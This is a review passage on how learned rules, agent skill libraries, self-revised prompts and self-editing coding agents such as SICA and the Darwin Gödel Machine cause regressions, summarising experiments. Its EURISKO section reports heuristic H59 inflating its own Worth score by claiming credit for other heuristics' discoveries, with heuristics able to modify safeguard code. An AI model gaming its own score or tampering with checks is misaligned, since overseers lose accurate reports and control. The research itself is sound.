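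Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO wrote some rules that were too general. It explored fields such as number theory, circuit design and a naval war game using rules of thumb called heuristics, and it could write new heuristics by altering old ones. Before running a heuristic, EURISKO checked quickly whether it might be relevant, then checked more carefully. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes a successful heuristic called H12, whose quick check required several conditions to hold at once. EURISKO made a copy for which any one of them was enough. The copy passed the quick check much more often but was relevant no more often, so the extra checking was wasted.

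EURISKO detected this, deleted the copy and wrote several heuristics to prevent a repeat. One forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Lenat recognised that this rule was also too general, so EURISKO gave each new heuristic only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed.

Such records are only useful if a rule cannot alter them. EURISKO gave each heuristic a score called Worth, on a scale up to 1,000, and one of its first self-generated heuristics, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat's team couldn't see why at first. After watching it closely, they found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it got credit for other heuristics' results though it had discovered nothing itself.

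Other things being equal, EURISKO chose heuristics with higher Worth first, so an idle heuristic such as H59, with a score of 999, could delay or displace heuristics that were useful for old tasks. Lenat does not report that H59 caused any particular failure, so this case shows a faulty Worth score but not a measured regression. Safeguards were hard to build because the heuristics could access all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. Lenat's team eventually put a small part of the code where the heuristics could not modify it.

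Lenat also did much of the filtering himself. During the work on the war game, he went through the results after about every 12 hours of running time and removed heuristics that seemed invalid or undesirable. We can therefore learn little from EURISKO's successes about how it would have performed if its bad heuristics had accumulated.

### What skills fixed and broke in office tasks

Tank and Nama's *The Regression Tax* (July 2026) is a much larger test of pure addition, this time with language-model agents. Tank and Nama ran three agents on 486 office tasks, first without skills and then with each of three skill libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs. The agents were OpenCode with MiniMax-M2.7, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

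The tasks came from two benchmarks. In OfficeQA-Pro (94 tasks), the agent answers questions about long US Treasury documents, usually with a number that must be within about 1% of the correct value. In SpreadsheetBench (392 tasks), it edits a workbook to solve a problem posted on an Excel forum.

An analyst procedure read the records of each agent's runs without skills and listed recurring, fixable causes of failure. Three skill-writing procedures, one from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one by Tank and Nama, each turned the list into a library of 3 to 23 skills. The agent then reran the benchmark with one library available and everything else unchanged.

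With 3 agents, 3 libraries and 2 benchmarks, there are 18 comparisons with the runs without skills. Added up over the three libraries, the results were:

| Agent | Benchmark | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Losses as a share of gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCode | OfficeQA-Pro | 45 | 31 | 69% |
| Codex | OfficeQA-Pro | 44 | 37 | 84% |
| Claude Code | OfficeQA-Pro | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| OpenCode | SpreadsheetBench | 155 | 115 | 74% |
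| Codex | SpreadsheetBench | 88 | 73 | 83% |
| Claude Code | SpreadsheetBench | 188 | 55 | 29% |
| All | Both | 553 | 324 | 59% |

Adding a library broke between 2 and 41 tasks in each of the 18 comparisons. The 324 losses are about 11% of the successes the agents could have lost. The same task can count up to three times for an agent, once per library. Gains exceeded losses in every comparison, so no library lowered the pass rate.

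The losses also affect which library ranks best. For Claude Code on OfficeQA-Pro, the library from OpenAI's procedure gained the most tasks, 12, but lost 7. The library from Anthropic's procedure gained 10 and lost 2, so its net gain was larger, at 8 tasks compared with 5.

Anthropic's procedure tests each skill on sample prompts and keeps it only if a measured run improved. OpenAI's procedure checks the structure of the skill files but never measures what a skill does. Across all the comparisons, Anthropic's library lost 104 tasks and OpenAI's lost 116, a surprisingly small difference. A skill that helps with the sample prompts can still harm other tasks.

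Chance could explain a large part of both the 324 losses and the 553 gains. Tank and Nama ran the agents only once per task under each condition, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance. In all, 20% of the task-by-task comparisons changed outcome, not far above the 17.3% for the unchanged agent in *ComponentBench*, though the tasks and agents differ. After a correction for making 18 comparisons, only the three improvements for Claude Code on SpreadsheetBench remained statistically significant.

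The gains may also be smaller on new tasks, because the skills drew on failures from the same benchmarks that Tank and Nama used to test them.

Some losses were grading errors. The program that graded SpreadsheetBench could not compute certain modern Excel functions, so it marked correct formulas wrong if they used those functions. In one task, Codex without skills used an older style of lookup formula and passed. With a skill library, it used AGGREGATE, which was just as correct, and scored zero. Tank and Nama attribute 32 of the 243 losses on SpreadsheetBench to this fault.

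### Skills that led agents to the wrong figure

For each lost OfficeQA-Pro task, Tank and Nama compared the agent's records with and without skills. They classified 59 of the 81 losses as grounding displacement, meaning that the agent read the right inputs without skills but used the wrong table, date range or definition after opening a skill.

One question asked for the difference between US public-works spending in 1934 and in 1946. Without skills, the OpenCode agent read 549 and 407 million dollars and correctly answered 142. With a skill library, it opened a skill for navigating the documents, took 949 as the 1934 figure, and answered 542. The agent subtracted correctly both times. Over-general rules do harm in the way this skill did, by replacing a step that the agent already did well.

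Tank and Nama also looked for verification displacement, where following a skill's procedure keeps the agent from checking its own result. They found few clear cases. Three losses combined it with a grounding error, and none came from it alone. Their example of this kind of error is a question about the absolute percentage change in a fund's assets. The agent answered +4.815 without skills and −4.816 with them, an error it could have caught by checking the sign.

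One of the two researchers assigned all these labels, and nobody else repeated the classification. An agent can also misread a table by chance while a skill is open. In the public-works case, a misreading caused the wrong answer, but a single run can't show that the skill caused the misreading.

The losses on SpreadsheetBench were harder to classify. Apart from the 32 grading errors, Tank and Nama could say only that the agent had opened a skill in 46 of the losses, and that another 70 looked like the effect of a skill it had not opened. The remaining 95 had no clear cause.

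### Skills that changed answers without being used

A skill has a short description and a longer body of instructions. The harness keeps the descriptions in the prompt at every step to show the model which skills are available, and loads a body only when the agent opens that skill. The descriptions can therefore influence an answer even if the agent opens no skills, which Tank and Nama call osmosis.

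Agents often did not open the skills. Codex read a skill file on at least 99% of OfficeQA-Pro tasks but on at most 1% of SpreadsheetBench tasks. OpenCode opened a skill on 73 to 91% of OfficeQA-Pro tasks and 5 to 14% of SpreadsheetBench tasks.

In one OfficeQA-Pro question, Claude Code had to calculate an average customs-duty rate. Without skills, it correctly answered 37.708%. With each of the three skill libraries, it answered 38.757%, although it never opened a skill. Descriptions in all three libraries contained the word "revised", and Claude Code seemed to get the wrong answer by looking for a revised figure.

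A spreadsheet task asked for "the number of the last day" in a list of dates. The last date was 10 January 2024, so the right answer was 10. OpenCode wrote 10 without skills, but with each skill library it wrote 45301, the serial number by which Excel stores that date, even though it didn't open a skill. One skill description mentioned Excel number formats, including integers, and the model's reasoning with the libraries used similar words.

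Tank and Nama argue that three separately written libraries would be unlikely to produce the same wrong answer by chance. But all three are compared with the same single run, which may have been correct by luck. Suppose an agent without skills answers a question correctly only one time in four, and otherwise makes the same mistake. Even if the libraries have no effect, a correct comparison run and three identical wrong answers would occur about one time in ten. Among hundreds of tasks, a few such cases would be unremarkable. Running the agent without skills another ten times on these two questions would largely settle whether the libraries caused the errors.

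Such an effect is still quite plausible. Tank and Nama cite earlier experiments in which irrelevant sentences in a maths problem made language models reason worse, and the description of an unopened skill is often irrelevant to the task too.

Tank and Nama conclude that osmosis helps more often than it harms. They compare hundreds of gains on SpreadsheetBench where OpenCode or Codex opened no skill with 70 losses to osmosis. The comparison is uneven because they counted every such gain, but counted a loss only if there was some sign that a description had influenced the answer. If losses are counted the same way as gains, there are about 220 gains and up to 182 losses. Descriptions may still help on balance, but much less clearly.

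### What carries over from the rule systems

In both kinds of system, an over-general method does damage by taking over cases that the system already handled well, so the better method never runs.

Learned methods also slow both kinds of system, though in slightly different ways. An agent's model processes every skill description at every step, much as PRODIGY tested every control rule at every state. It loads a skill's body only when needed, which is closer to retrieving a case. Francis and Ram's analysis therefore suggests that long descriptions waste more time than long bodies. Expensive chunks have no close counterpart in agents, because reading one more description does not trigger a search through thousands of combinations.

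Minton's formula is not enough for skills because it counts only time. PRODIGY could ignore correctness because it derived its rules logically. Nobody proves a skill correct before an agent uses it, and saved time does not make up for a wrong answer. A usable version of the formula would need to subtract a penalty for each task the skill breaks.

Soar's remedy is also hard to apply to language models. Tambe and colleagues could bound the computation each rule required by restricting the formal language the rules were written in, but nobody has a comparable way to bound how an English sentence affects a language model.

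Osmosis, in which a skill affects an agent that hasn't opened it, is new. In PRODIGY or Soar, a rule whose conditions don't hold only adds matching time, so a log of rule use and matching time captures a rule's whole effect. A log of the skills an agent opened would have missed both the customs-duty case and the spreadsheet date. Preventing the agent from opening a harmful skill may not help either, if the skill's description stays in the prompt. Tank and Nama recommend testing an agent in three conditions: with no library, with the descriptions alone, and with the full skills. Their own experiment lacked the descriptions-only condition, so it couldn't separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the instructions.

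## How rewriting a stored method removes behaviour other tasks need

A stored skill or prompt can serve many tasks, but a system often edits it because of a single failure. If the failed task now succeeds, the edit looks good. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that this success does not show what else the edit has to preserve. In one of its cases, an edit narrowed the condition for loading a skill to a single customer. The skill stopped loading for everyone else, but the tests did not detect this because they covered only that customer, whose answers stayed the same.

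Suppose a skill serves 40 kinds of request and an edit breaks 4 of them. Success on the request that prompted the edit is almost no evidence that the other kinds still work, because the editor wrote the change to make that request succeed. Testing 5 kinds chosen at random would still miss all 4 broken ones 57% of the time.

The damage does not depend only on the size of the edit. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* derives this for a system whose small adjustments can no longer improve it on its old tasks:

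rise in old-task error ≈ ½ η² gᵀHg

Here η is the size of the step, g is the gradient of the error on the new tasks, which sets the step's direction, and H measures how sharply old-task error rises in each direction. Steps of the same small size barely affect the old tasks in some directions and harm them in others. The derivation assumes small, continuous changes, such as those to a model's weights. Text changes by whole words and sentences, so the formula is only an analogy for skills and prompts.

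Edits to stored text cause regressions for three reasons. An edit may remove a step that only some inputs need (a hidden dependency), and the fix is to restore the step. It may add rules for one kind of task to text that all tasks share, in which case the rules should apply only to that kind of task. Or the system may reword the text so often that details disappear, and it then needs the original wording to recover them.

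### A ranking change that drops duplicate removal

Yi and colleagues illustrate a hidden dependency with a constructed example. A skill retrieves passages from documents, calls a helper that removes duplicates, and then ranks the remaining passages. The ranking uses BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. An edit replaces BM25 with a cross-encoder, a neural network that processes the question and the passage together. The change is useful, but the new version no longer calls the helper.

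Say the model reads the three highest-ranked passages and needs passage C to answer:

| Passages retrieved, best first | Top three before the edit | Top three after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| A, A, A, B, C | A, B, C | A, A, A |

Both versions can answer from the first set of passages, but only the old version can answer from the second. The edited version would pass tests without duplicates and might score higher on them because it ranks better. Yi and colleagues' procedure also checks the steps an agent takes, so a rule requiring duplicate removal before ranking exposes the fault. The repair restores the helper and keeps the cross-encoder.

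Skills can also depend on each other. Yi and colleagues assembled 180 cases in which a system edited two skills with at least one shared helper in the same round. Each edit had to pass only the tests for its own skill. Both skills kept working in 71.2% of the cases, one broke in 19.9%, and both broke in 8.9%. The researchers chose only cases with shared helpers, so the figures show that separate tests miss such faults but not how common the faults are.

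### Measuring interference and forgetting

A shared text can cause regressions even if every rule in it is right for the task that produced it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, measured this for three methods of self-revision. All three used the model Gemini 3.6 Flash and left its weights unchanged:

- GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every task.
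- Meta-Harness has a coding agent edit the prompt, notes, skill files and harness code. It keeps an edit only if accuracy improves on tasks from the current block.
- ReasoningBank leaves the prompt alone. It saves a lesson after each task, and for a new task it retrieves the one lesson whose original task is most similar.

The tasks came from three benchmarks. In BIRD, the agent answers questions by querying a database. In BFCL, it serves a user's requests by calling functions, for example to book travel. In ScienceWorld, it carries out experiments in a simulated world described in text. Chen and colleagues arranged these into four streams, each a sequence of blocks with 50 training tasks of one kind:

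- Topic drift: three BIRD databases in turn, covering Formula 1 racing, a programming community and thrombosis.
- Workflow drift: first BFCL-Miss, where requests lack a necessary detail and the agent must ask for it, then BFCL-Base, where the user supplies every detail and needless questions count against the agent.
- Domain drift: ScienceWorld, then BFCL-Base, then the Formula 1 database.
- Compound drift: the programming database, the Formula 1 database, BFCL-Miss and BFCL-Base.

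The agent learned only whether it had succeeded at each training task. Nobody told it when a new block began. After every block, the researchers tested it on held-out tasks of all the kinds in the stream, with eight attempts per task, and calculated two kinds of loss for each kind of task:

interference = average of max(0, starting accuracy − current accuracy) over the tests before its block

forgetting = max(0, accuracy at the end of its block − accuracy at the end of the stream)

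For example, GEPA's agent started the compound stream at 52.3% on BFCL-Miss. It averaged 6.1 points below that over the two database blocks, which is the interference. Training on BFCL-Miss then raised it to 14.0 points above the start, and it finished the stream 12.0 points above, so the forgetting was 2.0 points.

The next table gives averages, in percentage points, over the kinds of task in each stream. "Learned" is the gain over starting accuracy, measured at the end of each kind's own block, and "lost" is interference plus forgetting.

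| Stream | GEPA learned | GEPA lost | Meta-Harness learned | Meta-Harness lost | ReasoningBank learned | ReasoningBank lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | 1.7 | 4.8 | −2.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Workflow | 11.0 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 4.8 |
| Domain | 4.7 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Compound | 7.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| All four | 6.2 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

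Averaged over the streams, self-revision still raised accuracy from start to finish, by 3.7 points for GEPA, 2.5 for ReasoningBank and 1.4 for Meta-Harness. GEPA learned the most and lost the most. Meta-Harness lost little on topic and workflow drift, mainly because its admission test rejected at least half of the proposed edits. Without that test, its losses rose to 3.1 and 5.5 points respectively.

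Random variation alone makes both measures in the table positive, because they count drops but not rises. The unchanged starting agent scored from 77.1% to 79.2% on BFCL-Base in different streams, which suggests that a loss of one or two points could be chance.

### Database rules in a prompt for every task

In the compound stream, accuracy on BFCL-Miss fell before the agent had trained on any BFCL task. After the two database blocks, it was 6.8 points below its starting value with GEPA and 4.8 points below with Meta-Harness. By then, both methods had added database rules to the shared prompt, telling the agent to explore the available files and test its commands before answering. This is good advice for writing a database query, but on BFCL-Miss the agent should ask the user for the missing detail. From reading the prompts, Chen and colleagues conclude that the rules pushed the agent to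 call lookup tools instead. Deleting the rules and rerunning the same tasks would test this explanation directly.

Training on later blocks also displaced what the agent had learned from earlier ones. On topic drift, GEPA's agent was 7.5 points above its starting accuracy on the Formula 1 database after training on it. As GEPA rewrote the prompt for the other two databases, the Formula 1 rules' share of the strategy text fell from 100% to 75% and then 40%. The agent's accuracy on the Formula 1 database fell to 3.5 points above its starting level and then to 2.0 points below it.

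Performance seems to depend more on which rules survive a rewrite than on how much text does. When the compound stream moved from databases to BFCL-Miss, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice (3,386 characters) into one of 1,034 characters. By the end of the stream, the agent had lost its 4-point gain on the Formula 1 database but kept 6 points of its 7-point gain on the programming database, even though the text from that block had shrunk to 15% of the prompt.

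Some of the largest losses came from workflow drift, where the second block rewards behaviour that looks like the opposite of what the first rewarded. After BFCL-Miss, GEPA's agent asked for clarification without calling a tool in 29.8% of attempts on those tasks, up from about 5% at the start. GEPA then rewrote the prompt for BFCL-Base, telling the agent to act without asking. The share of attempts in which it asked for clarification without calling a tool fell to 11.2%, and accuracy on BFCL-Miss dropped by 13 points. In the compound stream, a single accepted Meta-Harness edit overwrote the earlier rule in the prompt, the notes and the skill files, and the same measure fell from 60.8% to 8.5%.

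An agent that asks when a detail is missing and otherwise acts would do well on both kinds of task. GEPA came close to this in the compound stream, where it finished 12 points above its starting score on BFCL-Miss and 5 points above it on BFCL-Base. The forgetting on workflow drift was therefore avoidable, but the BFCL-Base tasks never lacked a detail, so nothing in them favoured keeping the condition about missing details.

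Chen and colleagues tried mixing the four kinds of task from the compound stream in random order, so that every kind would keep supplying feedback. GEPA's final advantage fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, and the agent ended up below its starting accuracy on both databases. Meta-Harness's advantage rose slightly, from 0.8 to 1.9. So the order of the blocks can't be GEPA's whole problem. The different kinds of task still had to share the limited space in one prompt.

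### When adding text prevents forgetting

On domain drift, GEPA kept all six ScienceWorld sections of its strategy text word for word and added new ones. The text grew from 4,372 characters after ScienceWorld to 5,650 after BFCL-Base and 7,621 after the Formula 1 database. Chen and colleagues measured no forgetting.

Nothing in GEPA requires it to add text this way. Chen and colleagues think it did so because the three domains share no tools or observations. But databases and BFCL are also different domains, and GEPA compressed the database advice when it moved between them in the compound stream, so a developer can't rely on the model to choose the safe kind of edit every time.

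Keeping every old rule doesn't prevent interference either. On the same domain-drift stream, the ScienceWorld rules lowered accuracy on BFCL-Base by 5.5 points before the BFCL-Base block began. An added rule needs a stated condition for when it applies, or a program that shows it only for relevant tasks.

ReasoningBank tries to do the latter by retrieving lessons by similarity. This worked on domain drift once each kind of task had its own lessons. The agent never retrieved a lesson from another domain, and there was no forgetting. It failed on workflow drift because requests in BFCL-Miss and BFCL-Base use nearly the same language. By the end, the agent retrieved a BFCL-Base lesson in 52% of its attempts on BFCL-Miss, and accuracy had fallen 8 points from its peak. The old lessons were still in storage, but the agent no longer retrieved them often enough.

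Additions to a stored method can also cause failures as they accumulate. In an experiment in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, a language model revised a customer-service workflow that initially handled simple airline, retail and telecom tasks. When the workflow failed on complex tasks, the model often added another validation step. Each step made sense for the failure that prompted it, but together they caused the workflow to reject valid actions that were slightly unusual and to give up on tasks it could have rescued.

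After the revisions, this workflow solved 41.8% of the simple tasks on average. For a second copy, the researchers reminded the revising model of the original workflow's goals and output rules, and that copy solved 52.8%. It also solved more of the complex tasks, 33.4% against 23.9%, so preserving the old behaviour did not hinder learning. The gap on simple tasks may be less reliable than it looks, because the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 14, 30 and 24 tasks, where 11 points is about eight tasks in total.

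### A context that collapsed in one step

A rewrite can lose information even when the method doesn't have to make room for a new kind of task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that kept notes on how to use everyday apps such as email. A model rewrote all of the notes at each step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes.

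The researchers call this context collapse. This single case shows how suddenly such a loss can happen, but not how often. The accumulated notes had raised the score by only 3 points, but the collapse lowered it by almost 10, so presumably the 122 tokens that remained were misleading, or chance added to the drop.

Zhang and colleagues address this by storing the notes as separate items. The model proposes new items, and ordinary code adds them to the list, so no model rewrites the notes as a whole. Each item has a number and counts of how often it helped and misled the agent. The code also deletes near-duplicates, so it could still remove an item that differs from another in one important detail.

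Itemised storage preserves bad advice as reliably as good advice. On a task of labelling terms in financial documents, the model scored 70.7% without notes. With itemised notes, it scored 76.7% when it could see the right answers while updating the notes, but only 67.3% when it could not.

### Repeated rewriting and what the model already knows

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a slower version of the same loss in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. They gave a model an expert-written skill and a one-sentence topic, and asked it to identify problems and improve the skill. The model saw no tasks or results. It then kept rewriting its own version, for thirty rounds in total, and an agent based on the same model used the skill.

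Six models rewrote skills on three benchmarks. SkillsBench has 87 multi-step tasks, such as office work and software engineering. LogicBench contains logic questions, and MedCalc-Bench contains medical calculations. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. With the final skills, the models did no better on LogicBench than with no skill, and slightly worse on MedCalc-Bench.

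The decline on SkillsBench is too consistent to be noise. One of the models, GPT-5.6-Luna, ran the whole benchmark sixteen times with the original skills and sixteen times with the final, rewritten ones, and scored lower with the final skills every time. It solved 14 tasks at least once with the original skills but never with the final ones, and the reverse was true of only 2.

To find out what the skills had lost, Guo and colleagues split each expert-written original into items such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code. They also had each model write ten skills from the topic alone. If none of the ten contained an item, the model was unlikely to come up with it unaided. Only 23.1% of these unfamiliar items survived thirty rewrites, compared with 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten. A language model judged which items had survived, and a second model that repeated the judgments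 for 20 tasks found a similar gap.

Repeated rewriting makes this loss hard to reverse. Each rewrite starts from the previous one, so once an unfamiliar item is gone, the model has no source for it. A familiar item can come back because the model can produce it without seeing it in the previous version. Among the items that the first rewrite removed from the SkillsBench skills, 30% of those found in at least one of the ten skills were back after thirty rounds, compared with 6% of the unfamiliar ones.

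### Restoring the lost items

Losing unfamiliar items could be harmless if the tasks did not need them. Guo and colleagues tested this by putting lost items back into the final skills, after removing any sentences that contradicted them. One version got back only the unfamiliar items, one only the other lost items, and one got everything. The table gives average pass rates in percent:

| Benchmark | Original skill | After 30 rewrites | Other lost items restored | Unfamiliar items restored | All lost items restored |
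| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillsBench | 40.2 | 25.7 | 30.1 | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| LogicBench | 86.2 | 71.4 | 75.0 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 83.1 | 84.4 |

Restoring the unfamiliar items recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points lost on SkillsBench, twice as much as restoring the others. However, rewriting had removed more unfamiliar items, so more of them were restored. A second experiment controlled for this by deleting equal numbers of words from the original skills, a little under a quarter of the text. Deleting unfamiliar items lowered the pass rate of two models by 4.6 points on average, while deleting other items raised it by 0.6. The difference is only four or five tasks per model, but it is consistent with the restoration experiment.

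The rewritten skills did worse than the originals on all three benchmarks, even after all the lost items were restored. The rewrites had evidently done other damage, perhaps by adding unhelpful text or disrupting the order of the instructions.

The most severe losses came from rewriting the customer-service policies of an airline and a retailer, which contain rules that a model can't work out from general knowledge. GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's fell from 72.6% to 18.9%. Restoring the lost rules of this kind raised the pass rates to 48.2% and 37.8%, respectively. Restoring the other lost rules did not raise GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate and raised GPT-6.1-Sol's by less than a percentage point.

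Using a different model to do the rewriting is unlikely to solve the problem. When GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol used each other's rewritten SkillsBench skills, both did worse than with the originals. Models tend to lack the same knowledge. On average, 82% of the items unfamiliar to one model were also unfamiliar to another.

These experiments began with expert-written skills and told the model to improve them thirty times, whether or not they needed it. A system that edits a skill only after a failure may lose less, but its skills are also at risk because they contain lessons from past failures, which the model probably did not already know. Feedback protects only the knowledge that current tasks use, as GEPA's compressed database advice shows.

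### Marking the unfamiliar items

Guo and colleagues' remedy, SkillDiff, leaves the expert's text as it is. It compares the original skill with ten that the model wrote unaided, and tags each instruction that appears in none of them. According to a note at the top, the agent should carry the tagged instructions into its plan exactly as written. For an average skill, this adds 31 tags and 129 words in total.

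SkillDiff raised the pass rates of all six agents on SkillsBench by between 1.1 and 12.6 points, with an average of 4.8. Each agent ran only once with SkillDiff's tags and once without. GPT-5.6-Luna's score with unchanged skills had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs, so most of the individual gains could be chance. The probability of all six agents improving by chance is about 1 in 64, so the tags probably help, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

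SkillDiff doesn't rewrite skills, so it avoids the damage that rewriting causes, but it also can't update a skill whose tools or conventions have changed. For that case, Guo and colleagues suggest letting the model rewrite everything except the unfamiliar items, though they have not yet tested this.

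## What goes wrong when an agent edits its own program

A coding agent can work on its own harness as it would on any other codebase, while the language model inside stays the same. Most such systems repeat a loop:

1. Choose a parent from the versions built so far.
2. Have the parent edit a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
3. Run the child on a benchmark and record its score.
4. Keep the child as a possible future parent, or discard it.

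If a bad edit in step 2 damages the file-editing tool, the child does worse on benchmark tasks and also has to make the next edit with the damaged tool. A faulty compiler spreads its mistakes in a similar way, although a language model can sometimes work around a bad tool.

Step 3 should expose this damage, but the score can stay level while the child fails tasks that its parent solved, and the score can also rise by luck.

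### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) describe in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, always takes the best version so far as the parent. "Best" means the highest utility:

utility = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

Cost and time are measured per problem, and utility is halved on any problem where the agent runs out of time. Under this formula, saving a dollar or 30 seconds per problem adds as much utility as 5 percentage points of score. A child can therefore fail tasks that its parent solved and still become the next parent because it is cheaper or faster.

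SICA ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and edited itself 15 times, at a cost of about $7,000. Each version attempted 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, and two sets of exercises in editing files and finding definitions in code. The table shows some of the scores, in percent:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | File editing | Finding definitions |
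| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17 | 65 | 82 | 35 |
| 3 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 33 |
| 4 | 38 | 54 | 88 | 31 |
| 12 | 44 | 64 | 91 | 38 |
| 13 | 27 | 61 | 86 | 40 |
| 14 | 53 | 67 | 94 | 34 |
| 15 | 51 | 71 | 91 | 40 |

The first version of SICA could only overwrite whole files, which was slow, and it soon wrote itself tools for editing parts of a file. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early improvement to faster and cheaper editing. The speed helped because each problem had a five-minute limit.

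Eight of the 15 new versions scored lower on SWE-bench Verified than the version before. Version 4 scored 16 points higher than version 3 on that benchmark but 10 points lower on LiveCodeBench, and the average of the four scores rose by only 2.5 points.

The largest fall came at version 13, which lost 17 points on SWE-bench Verified while the other scores moved by 5 points or less. If a fifth of the tasks change outcome between identical runs, the difference in score between two runs of 50 tasks has a standard deviation of about 6 points. A 17-point fall is therefore probably not all luck, even though it was the worst of 15 steps. The damage didn't last, because SICA could go back to a better version for its next edit.

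Reverting to old code does not remove every effect of a bad edit, because SICA also reads the records of earlier versions when it looks for something to improve. Robeyns and colleagues found that a poor early idea, such as caching open files, often led to more proposals on the same theme.

SICA improved little in a second experiment, on difficult mathematics and science questions. The model o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on the two question sets, while the agent built around it averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning steps SICA added interrupted the model's own reasoning.

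### How a small benchmark rewards luck

Choosing the best of many noisy scores favours lucky versions. Suppose 16 versions all have a true pass rate of 50%, and each attempts 50 tasks. If their results vary independently, the best will score about 62% on average. SICA's versions shared the same tasks, so their errors would be correlated and the effect would be smaller. Luck could easily determine which of several good versions becomes the next parent, though it can't explain a rise from 17% to 53%.

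*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies models that rewrite their own instructions. When the loop used 16 tasks to choose between versions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than on held-out ones. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposed changes were real improvements, so a loop with a small benchmark has many chances to accept a harmful one.

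A lucky score may also block good changes, because every later version has to beat it. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this but could not isolate the cause. Their experiments changed instructions rather than code, but SICA's selection step has the same weakness.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The DGM tests its changes on a benchmark instead.

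For each new version, the reasoning model o1 usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then implements that improvement in its own code. The child attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the strongest children attempt another 140.

The DGM keeps its versions in an archive. The admission test is only that the child runs and can still edit a codebase, so a child that scores lower than its parent gets in too. The DGM then picks parents at random, with each version's chance proportional to a weight:

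weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

A version that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the DGM is almost three times as likely to choose it than the first. Even a version that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.05, so the search can still return to it.

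Zhang and colleagues compared the full DGM with three variants, each starting from about 20% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages. The best scores, in percent, were:

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always edits the best version | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Uses the first version to make every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
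| Always edits the latest working version | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The last variant had no archive, so it had to build on each working child, however bad, and it barely improved. With the archive, the DGM could abandon a bad line or persist with a promising one. Twice on the path to its best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, a child scored lower than its parent but later had descendants that beat every earlier version.

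The table makes the comparison look more certain than it is. The public logs contain only one run per variant, and a single DGM run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The Polyglot scores come from the same 50 tasks that the DGM used to choose between versions. Its best agent scored 38.0% on those tasks but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Choosing versions that happened to do well on the 50 tasks would produce this kind of gap.

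Many changes left the agent without the basic ability to edit code. Only 51.3% of the agents that the full DGM generated on SWE-bench could still do so, and the share was 32.5% when the first version of the agent made every change. Losing this ability was the most severe kind of regression in the experiment but also the easiest to detect, and the DGM discarded the agents that had lost it.

### What a typical edit repaired and broke

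The DGM's public logs list each version's result on every task it attempted, so a reader can count the tasks that each edit fixed and broke. Rong He (2026) found in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* that a typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Child versions that worked scored on average 1.1 points higher than their parents, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points.

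If the score differences between parent agents and their working children roughly follow a bell curve, about 44% of those children scored lower than their parents. Half of the attempts produced no working agent, so by that estimate about seven in ten edits either failed or lowered the score. Each version attempted each task only once, so some of the apparent losses and gains are due to chance.

Selection could have raised the DGM's score from 20% to 50% even if its edits did as much harm as good on average. Rong He simulated the search with edits that had no average effect but varied as much as the real ones. The best simulated version reached a median of 51% with an archive and 24% without one, close to the real results of 50% and 23%. The simulation doesn't prove that the DGM improved only through selection.

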